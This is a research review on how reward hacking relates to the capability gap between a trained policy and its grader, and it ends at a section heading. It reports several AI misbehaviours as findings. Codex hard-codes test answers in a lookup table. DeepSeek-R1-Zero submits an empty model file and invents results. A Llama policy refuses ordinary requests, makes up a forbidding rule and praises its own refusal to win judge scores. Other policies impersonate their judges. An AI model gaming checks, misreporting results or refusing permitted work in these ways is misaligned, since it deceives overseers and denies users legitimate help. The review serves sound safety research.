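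A source document can have the same effect as a reference answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges check claims with and without the source documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The best judge without the document had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, and the worst judge with it had 0.775. In another test, an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The judge found nothing wrong with this cautious answer until it saw the passages, one of which gave a price per square foot.

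Giving judges more material can make them less precise. When Kumar and colleagues asked judges to check news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided. A good summary can differ from the reference in many ways without being wrong.

References also narrow the difference between strong and weak graders. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a reference-based method raised the average accuracy of 11 judges from 72.3% to 79.1%, and the smaller judges gained more. A gap score would not reflect this improvement. But a reference is available only if somebody already has the answer or the source, and developers most need a grader for problems that nobody has solved.

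### Stronger graders on average

There is good evidence that stronger models usually grade better, which is an argument for general scores. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared 12 models' accuracy on three judging benchmarks with their results on a general leaderboard that contains no judging tasks. The correlation was 0.96, or 0.89 without three models from one family. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that bigger models were generally better at answering questions and at judging answers. Zhou et al. and Lu et al. found the same overall trend.

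A developer who knows nothing else should therefore start with the strongest grader available. But these correlations come from models that differ widely in ability and average over many policies, so they are a poor guide to choosing between similar graders for one policy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it grades, on problems with known answers. Two hundred wrong answers from the policy are enough to estimate the share the judge catches, with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. The estimate holds only until training changes the policy's answers.

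## Skill at exploiting a grader as distinct from general ability

Exploit skill is how well a policy produces outputs that a grader wrongly accepts, as distinct from how well it solves the task. Some of what a policy learns in training may be exploit skill rather than ability to solve the task. For example, a student who knows little maths still has some exploit skill if they have noticed that the examiner checks only the last line.

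A model that could fool its grader may still not do it. How often it does so when it can is its inclination, and the hacking rates that researchers report mix the two:

hacking rate = chance of seeing a usable exploit × chance of using it

Suppose one model finds an exploit in 50% of tasks and uses it 10% of the time, while another finds one in 5% of tasks and always uses it. Both hack on 5% of tasks. If training then rewards hacking until both models use every exploit they find, the first model's rate rises to 50%, while the second's stays at 5% until it learns new exploits.

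*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separately measured how well models understood their evaluator's weaknesses when probed directly and how often they hacked. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest understanding score in the comparison, 0.82, but its hack rate of 0.48 was lower than those of the other instruction-tuned models. Base models of similar size hacked about as often (0.45 to 0.50) with understanding scores of only 0.60 to 0.65. The paper suggests that safety behaviour partly kept the Llama model from acting on its understanding.

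Instructions can change a model's inclination to exploit a grader without changing its skill at doing so. In *Invitations to Search* (2026), a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes found a loophole and left it alone, apparently because its job was to write code. Exploitation stayed at 2% or less when the agent was told that nothing it did would persist, or that the task was only an exercise, with 50 runs for each. Some changes to the agent's stated goal changed the exploitation rate by more than 15 percentage points.

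Finding an exploit can also take time. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and the solution hidden where they could find it. Models often needed several games to discover the hack, and those that had used it once were much more likely to use it again. So a short test would give some of these models a low hacking rate only because it ended too soon.

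### A Go program that loses to beginners

The clearest case of skill at exploitation without general ability dates from 2022 and comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that was already much stronger than the best humans, yet it lost to one of the researchers, a Go novice. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, also a novice's level.

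Go programs usually learn by playing themselves, but the adversary learned by playing frozen copies of KataGo. It started from random play and faced weak versions first, then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves, and it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human would see this trap coming. Letting the adversary look further ahead than usual didn't help it and may have hurt, although looking further ahead would normally help a player that wins by playing good Go.

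By the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate against KataGo puts the adversary about 620 points above it. That would make the adversary the best player in the world, but its games against people put it near the bottom. Any rating in between would mispredict its results against both kinds of opponent. The adversary usually beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no set of ratings can fit all three results.

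Rating the adversary separately on Go and on exploiting opponents doesn't solve the problem either. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that KataGo had overtaken early in its own training. It also did poorly against an early, weaker version of KataGo. It exploited the stronger KataGo more easily than these weaker players because it had practised on the stronger version.

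The weakness was more widespread than these win rates indicate. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trap from the game records and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero. Both programs had the weakness, but the adversary's method of exploiting it was fitted to KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trap was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the trap.

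*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly, training new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Best reported win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the trap | 92% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 90% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The first defence produced a program that never lost to the original adversary. Retraining the adversary to beat that program took only 8% of the computing power used for the defence. Another adversary beat a defended version of KataGo in 91% of games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

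The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of its games when the defended program searched a moderate amount, but only 4% when it searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that fixed attacks are easy to stop, but not attackers that keep learning. A program's exploitability therefore depends heavily on how much the attacker practises against it, which neither side's rating measures.

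### Hacking gaps that shrink with ability

KataGo is an opponent, not a grader, and language models differ from Go programs in many ways. The evidence on language models also seems to conflict. *SpecBench* found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results for models with higher MMLU scores. The benchmark's design suggests an explanation other than ability making models more honest.

Each of its 30 tasks requires a coding agent to build a complete piece of software, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see one set of tests, each checking a single feature. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification passes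 both sets.

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between visible and hidden pass rates is roughly 100% minus the hidden pass rate. Ranking models by this gap therefore amounts to ranking them by how well their software works. A model that passes 60% of the hidden tests has a gap of about 40 points and one that passes 80% has a gap of about 20, whether or not either model looked for a weakness in the tests.

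Most of the failures were innocent in this way. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each feature as a separate piece that couldn't share information with the others. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. Adding tests didn't always help, since the gap on a compiler task rose by 25 points.

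Deliberate exploits were rare, but in one case OpenAI's coding agent Codex, asked to write a compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the lookup table because it scored higher.

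All of these gaps count as reward hacking in the broad sense, but they give little evidence about whether skill at exploiting a grader rises or falls with general ability. Building the lookup table took some ingenuity, and a weaker agent might not have thought of it.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts exploits directly. Agents carried out multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through log files, in an environment that contained shortcuts. Thaman logged every command and every file the agent opened or changed. Software flagged runs in which the agent took a shortcut, for example by reading the grader's own files, editing the evaluation code or making up an intermediate result. A separate check recorded whether the final answer was right. Thaman inspected 50 flagged runs by hand and found that 47 of the flags were correct.

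The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and the same pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. V3 exploited the environment in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). In one run, R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and worked out that the program never opened the trained model it required. R1-Zero then submitted an empty model file and invented results.

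| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |

R1-Zero solved slightly more tasks than V3 but exploited the grader 23 times as often. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 were almost equally good at the tasks, but on the standard versions Opus 4.5 never took a shortcut, while o3 did in more than a tenth of cases. Across all 13 models that Thaman tested, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate works out to only about 0.26.

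The two DeepSeek models differ in everything that happened after pretraining, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer by measuring the same models at several points in their training. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on a coding test rose from 0.03 after a first stage of training on examples to 0.17 after reinforcement learning. Under identical training, the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 0.38. The 8-billion-parameter model hacked less on this test than the two 7-billion-parameter ones, although the paper describes larger models as more vulnerable.

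The last column of the table helps separate skill from inclination. The harder versions offer the same shortcuts, but a typical successful run without them took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder versions. Their skills were the same on both versions, so most of the increase probably comes from inclination, although a longer task also gives a model more chances to come across a shortcut.

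This also helps explain how *SpecBench* and the DeepSeek comparison can both be right. General ability makes tasks easier to solve honestly, which leaves less reason to take shortcuts and results in fewer half-working programs that inflate the gap. Training on results can make a model more likely to take shortcuts, or better at finding them, without changing its general ability much. So a new model could easily have a smaller gap than its predecessor in *SpecBench* and a higher exploit rate in Thaman's tests.

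Both papers call what they measure reward hacking, but their methods measure different quantities, so it is sensible not to compare their numbers. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) followed the same rule in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies.

### Persuasion from scale and from training

When the grader is a person or a language model that reads an argument, persuasiveness is part of the skill at exploiting it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied where persuasiveness comes from in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how far their agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale.

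Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.59 points, or 1.83 among models the researchers post-trained in the same way. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.50 points apart. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a model would need about 160 times the pretraining compute to gain that much. Among models post-trained by their developers, size had no reliable effect.

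The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had a chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which had used an estimated 50 times as much computing power. A general capability score taken before and after would not have shown this gain, because the underlying model was the same.

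The method added only about 0.6 points on commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice. Training Llama models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

As persuasiveness rose, accuracy tended to fall. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate less often, by 12.5 percentage points, and choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. This resembles reward hacking, where the score is how much people change their minds. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the false claims were what made replies persuasive. Replies with many claims were more persuasive, and more of those claims were wrong, but telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

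Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, attribute persuasiveness to general capability instead. They tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On a question about immigration, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a real campaign advertisement. An earlier study had found an older model no more persuasive than advertisements.

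The experiments by Chen and colleagues can't support that explanation, because developers changed the later training of these models as well as their general ability. The ranking doesn't fit it well either. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall, although the researchers cite its score on a very hard exam, about double o3's, as a sign of how far models had advanced. An instruction to argue from facts also affected models differently, cutting GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13 but slightly raising those of the other three models in the experiment.

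The persuasion studies are good evidence that targeted training can matter more than scale. But their participants were all discussing politics, and a language model checking a proof may respond to quite different things, so we can't use them to estimate how large the difference is in grading.

### How far exploit skill follows general ability

A defender of general scores could reply that exploit skill still mostly rises with general ability, and a fair amount of evidence supports this. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 0.10 for understanding its evaluator's weaknesses and had a hack rate of 0.08, far below the models with 7 or 8 billion. Persuasiveness rose with scale when later training stayed the same. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied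 more than 600 pairs of models in which one tried to make the other misbehave. The gap between the two models' benchmark scores predicted success for most targets, with some outliers, and attackers' success tracked their social-science scores better than their STEM scores.

Among models that haven't practiced against a particular grader, general ability probably does predict skill at exploiting it. Many exploits take some reading and planning to find, and a model that can't follow the grader's code won't spot a mistake in it. A developer who knows only that one policy is much more capable than another should expect the more capable one to find more exploits.

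Knowledge of the grader can partly make up for a lack of ability. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) gives a weaker model the grader's source code and uses it to look for exploits. It also shares successful fixes between tasks. The resulting defences are meant to hold against a stronger model that has neither advantage.

Practice against one grader is the larger problem for the reply. A policy usually starts out as a capable general model, so it has general ability as well as practice, whereas the Go adversary was skilled only at its trap. But the adversary could query its opponent's network while choosing a move, which most policies can't do. A policy usually gets only a score after it has answered, so it may take longer to find a weakness.

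General ability can therefore help predict which exploits a policy finds at the start of training, but it is a much poorer guide to what the policy will do by the end. V3 and R1-Zero began as the same pretrained model, so a forecast of their exploit rates based on any capability score taken at that point would have been the same for both.

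## Training experiments that vary the policy and the grader separately

When a developer trains only one policy against several judges, the policy's score is the same in every comparison, so the policy–grader gap varies only with the judge's score. The results therefore can't separate an effect of the gap from an effect of the judge alone.

A simple formula makes the difference clearer:

speed of exploitation = a + p × c(policy) − g × c(grader)

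Let p be how much the training outcome changes with the policy's capability, and g how much it changes with the grader's, ignoring direction. If only the capability gap matters, p equals g, and if only the grader matters, p is zero. An experiment with one policy can measure only g, and an experiment with one grader can measure only p. A crossed design, which trains several policies against several graders, can measure both and show whether p changes from one grader to another.

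Crossed designs also provide policy-judge pairs with the same gap but different judges. If two policies score 40 and 60 and two judges score 50 and 70, the weaker judge leads the weaker policy by ten points, as the stronger judge does the stronger policy. If the gap determines how soon a judge fails, both judges should fail at about the same time. The stronger judge should last longer if the timing depends on the judge's own capability instead.

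### Larger policies against the same grader

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true or "gold" reward. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

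They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. With d as its square root, they found that under reinforcement learning

gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

The gold reward rises at first, peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, and then falls. α was about the same for every reward model, but β shrank steadily as the reward models grew. If α is 1, for example, reducing β from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4. A policy can therefore train much longer against a large reward model before it starts getting worse.

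Gao and colleagues also tried a 6-billion-parameter policy, once with a 12-million-parameter reward model and once with a 3-billion-parameter one. They thought the larger policy might overoptimise substantially faster. But the divergence at which the gold reward peaked, and the amount by which the proxy reward exceeded it, were almost the same for both policies. In the formula above, g was clearly positive and p was close to zero. (Wang writes that this result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, but the footnote in question is about how much data a reward model needs.) Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively.

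Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of data behind the grader. If M is the number of preference comparisons that trained the reward model and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. When data is the limit, doubling the improvement requires raising M, the number of comparisons, to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. The formula fitted the experiments very well, but it has no term for the policy's capability. The experiments couldn't have detected an effect of capability, because the same 4-billion-parameter model wrote every response.

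Two studies from 2026 varied the policy while keeping GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which checked answers against written criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters answered medical questions. A panel of three stronger models initially rejected about 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training for all three policies.

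In *Rubric Dropout*, larger policies received less undeserved credit. Late in training on medical questions, the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met but a stronger judge marked as unmet was 58% for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, 47% for one with 4 billion, and 40% for one with 8 billion.

This is partly because larger policies met more of the criteria, which left fewer for the judge to credit wrongly. If the gap determined the amount of exploitation, these figures should have risen with the policy's size.

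### Twelve pairs on school maths

Wang designed an experiment to separate a gap effect from a judge effect. The two policies are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of held-out GSM8K problems before training. The eight frozen judges come from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo-2 families. Four judged both policies and four judged only one, making 12 policy-judge pairs, each with two to four training runs.

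Judges start with different false positive rates, so Wang measures how much of the remaining room for error the policy has used up:

fooled fraction = (false positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

A judge that accepted 22% of wrong answers at the start and 54% later has a fooled fraction of 0.32/0.78, or 0.41. The onset describes how fast the policy exploits the judge. It is the first training step at which the fooled fraction reaches 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. Wang also reports onsets for a threshold of 0.3. The plateau, which is the fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, describes how far the exploitation goes.

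The gap is the judge's lead before training:

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the difference is logit 0.844 − logit 0.33 = 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. Subtracting solving skill from grading skill can give odd results. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, so its logit is 0. If the policy solves only 5% of problems, its logit is −2.94, and the guessing judge leads by 2.94, more than any judge in the experiment.

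These are the results for the four judges that graded both policies:

| Judge | Policy | Judge's lead | Onset (0.5) | Onset (0.3) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.29 | 21 | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 2.40 | 26 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.99 | 37 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 1.87 | 39 | 19 | 0.83 |
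| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.39 | 46 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 2.75 | 192 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 1.49 | 90 | 45 | 0.41 |

Wang chose the main comparison before running the 3-billion-parameter judge. That judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, while the 7-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 1.49 over the larger one. The smaller policy fooled its judge after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger policy. If a larger lead protected a judge, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long as the other. In a second pair chosen in advance, with leads of 1.76 and 0.99, the judge with the larger lead was also fooled sooner.

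The threshold of 0.5 is just above the 7-billion-parameter judge's plateau, so chance strongly affects when a run crosses it. But the main comparison also holds at 0.3, with a 2.6-fold difference. It also holds when Wang measures progress by KL divergence instead of training steps, so the smaller policy wasn't simply changing faster. However, only two of the four runs with the 7-billion-parameter judge have that measurement.

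The table also lets us compare the two policies under the same judge. If a wider gap made a judge easier to fool, the larger policy would fool each judge sooner. At the 0.3 threshold, the larger policy took longer with three of the judges and about the same time with the fourth. At 0.5, it was faster against the 7-billion-parameter judge, but Wang gives this little weight because the difference disappears at 0.3.

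These results support part of the strong claim. On each measure, the four judges rank in the same order against both policies, as they would if each had a single strength score. However, the order depends on the measure. The Llama judge held out longer than the Qwen judge of the same size but had a higher plateau.

Across all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between plateau and AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies fooled the better graders less. The plateau's correlation with the gap was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. The onset's correlations were 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero.

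Twelve pairs can't formally separate the two explanations, though. The gap is the logit of the AUC minus one constant for each policy, so only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish them. For both onset and plateau, the 95% interval for the difference between the correlations just reaches zero, and it should be wider because many pairs share a model. AUC also depends on which policy's answers are judged. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.844 on one policy's answers and 0.808 on the other's.

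Parameter counts were a much worse guide to the plateau. Against the smaller policy, three judges about 15 or 16 times its size (7 or 8 billion parameters) reached plateaus of 0.37 (Qwen2.5), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo-2). Within each model family, though, the larger judge had the lower plateau.

Wang barely tested a judge weaker than its policy. Only one pair had a judge smaller than the policy, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and it solved nearly as many of the problems (58.5%) as the policy did (61%). The policy fooled this judge about as quickly, and to about the same extent, as it fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but the two judges also differed in model family and prompt format.

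The wrong answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary mistakes. Of 220 that Wang examined, 127 used a wrong plan, 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 misread the problem. The experiment therefore shows how training moves a policy towards mistakes its judge already tended to miss. It is weaker evidence about policies that find deliberate tricks.

### A judge that falls behind its policy

The best evidence for the gap account comes from Kenton and colleagues, who study the case that Wang mostly leaves out. They train a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The policy soon becomes better than the judge at solving the problems. They measure the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, and count a fall in this correlation as reward hacking.

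When the policy trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its reward kept rising, but the verdicts' correlation with the truth fell steadily, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers included it by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

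Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The policy hacked this judge faster.

Their remedy is debate, which uses the policy's ability to help the judge. One copy of the policy solves the problem and another criticises the solution. The judge reads both and votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. The critic improves along with the policy, so the judge should get more help as it falls further behind.

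Debate kept the judge's performance stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training on the judge's verdicts alone and 77.3% for training with the answer key, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the two. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought no advantage with the normal judge. With the weakened judge, it helped further and raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic and no reply. We would expect this if weaker judges need more help.

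These results give good reason to worry about judges weaker than their policies, but they don't show that the gap is the cause. Every run started from the same policy, so the experiment measures g but not p. The policy overtook the judge during training, but it also got more practice against the judge over the same period. In Wang's experiment, false positive rates rose with practice even though the judges had started well ahead.

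The tricks that Kenton and colleagues describe don't obviously require more mathematical ability than the judge has. For example, a weaker model could also write a paragraph made to look like the judge's own. The judging format also changed the outcome with the same two models. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one. When critics had no word limit, they won almost every debate by writing at length.

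The results of the two experiments may be consistent, because the gap might matter little while the judge is ahead of the policy and a lot once the policy has overtaken it. Someone could test this by using the same Flash Lite judge to train a policy whose accuracy never exceeds the judge's 66%. If that policy hacked the judge just as quickly, the gap account would lose its best evidence.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

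If the judge matters more than the gap, developers still need to know how to measure the judge. The usual measure is static accuracy, or how often the judge is right on a fixed set of answers, but it can be a poor guide to how useful the judge is in training.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* studies creative writing, with Qwen3 models as both policies and judges. The judges choose the better of two stories, either after reasoning ("Thinking" judges) or immediately ("Answer-Only" judges). A 32-billion-parameter Answer-Only model, trained on votes from Reddit, rates the resulting policies. The study tested five judge sizes with a 4-billion-parameter policy and four policy sizes with a 4-billion-parameter judge, for a total of eight distinct combinations per type of judge.

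Thinking judges had higher static accuracy at every size. But in seven of the eight combinations, the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating, and the advantage was statistically clear in five of them. In a separate test of checkpoints from a single Thinking judge, the checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later one with 82.3%.

The study also has some evidence for the gap account. Under the 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end, around step 460. A more capable policy may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. But the 8-billion-parameter policy still reached the highest peak, and under the Answer-Only judge of the same size it kept improving until about step 450. Its early peak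 therefore depended on the type of judge, which a difference in capability scores doesn't include.

The comparison between the two types of judge is limited because they differed in training as well as in whether they reasoned, and because the model that rated the policies was itself an Answer-Only judge. When a different judge compared the policies in two of the combinations, it preferred the ones trained by Answer-Only judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one combination, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy began with the same line, so that policy had probably learned, to some extent, to produce what the rater scored highly.

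Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why an accurate reward model can still be a bad teacher. Accuracy depends only on the order in which the reward model ranks answers, but training also needs the scores to differ among the answers the policy writes. This spread, called the reward variance, depends on both the reward model and the policy.

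Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to answers that show their working and 0.1 to answers that don't. If a policy shows its working half the time, the reward variance is 0.4², or 0.16, and training pushes the policy toward showing its working. If another policy always shows its working, every answer gets 0.9, the variance is zero, and the policy learns nothing. A reward model that scored only the final number might teach the second policy well.

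Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from an inaccurate one, and that different starting policies can need different reward models. These two proofs use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

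The theory is about how fast a policy learns and doesn't directly predict exploitation. Low variance slows the rise of the proxy reward as well as the true one. A judge might therefore appear to resist exploitation in a short training run only because it gave the policy little to learn from.

### A trick that works on much stronger judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the gold scores and the examples for training the judges. The non-reasoning judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the main reasoning judges had 4 and 8 billion.

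Every policy trained by a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it severely. The judge's scores approached the maximum of 9 while the gold scores fell. With larger judges, the hacking came later and the gold scores peaked higher, but the hacking still happened. Policies trained by reasoning judges instead kept improving on the gold scores.

Static agreement with the gold model would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Another version of the smaller judge, which hadn't learned from the gold model's written reasoning, scored 85.1. That is less than a point below the first version, yet the policies trained against it hacked it in the usual way.

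But the high gold scores also came from hacking. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It then invented a rule forbidding the request and added an assessment praising its own refusal. They inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy. They rewrote the gold model's instructions several times to warn against it, but this didn't help.

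The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, slightly above the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored only 39.1%, but a later version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 86.2%. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are far ahead of Llama 3.1 8B by any general score, so anyone relying on a gap score would have considered them safe graders for that model.

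The policy was trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge, which learned to grade by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so a trick that fools this judge may well fool gpt-oss-120b too. In both this study and the creative-writing study, the judges that did best resembled the model that supplied the final scores. That could explain why reasoning judges did better here and Answer-Only judges did better in the creative-writing study.

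The policies trained with reasoning judges also improved slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then improved very quickly. Most of Wang's runs ended at step 150 or 200. The task and models were different, but a judge that looks safe after a few hundred steps may not be safe after a thousand.

### Equally capable policies with different habits

Lyu and colleagues used a crossed design in which the policies' general ability hardly varied. All their starting policies came from one 1.5-billion-parameter model. They differed in how often they tried 14 planted tricks, such as replying with only "Thought process:". The main experiment had 36 training runs and seven judges.

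Before training, they calculated each trick's exposure, which is the number of times per step that the policy should try it and get rewarded:

exposure = answers per step × how often the policy tries the trick × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 answers per step, a trick that the policy uses 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy uses only 0.5% of the time has an exposure of 1.2.

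In the 12 runs in which the policy began to exploit a trick, the first trick it exploited had the highest exposure every time, the highest acceptance rate in six runs, and the highest rate of attempts in two. Static accuracy was worse than guessing at predicting which tricks policies would exploit. For six further runs, each with only two planted tricks, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance and named the right trick every time.

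Exposure predicts only which trick appears first. In several runs, the policy later switched to a trick that the judge accepted more often. Once most answers use a trick that the judge usually accepts, that trick no longer earns an above-average reward, so a more reliable one can replace it.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, even tricks with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold. The training algorithm rewards an answer according to how many standard deviations it scores above the average for its group of eight. An answer scores 2.5 standard deviations above average if it is the only one in the group that the judge accepts, but only 0.54 above if it is one of six.

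A more capable policy solves more of a fixed set of problems honestly, so a trick that the grader accepts stands out less and training reinforces it less. This should make the stronger policy less likely to pick up a trick, even though its gap to the grader is wider. Developers who switch to harder problems as their policies improve would lose this protection.

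## What a profile of the gap would have to contain

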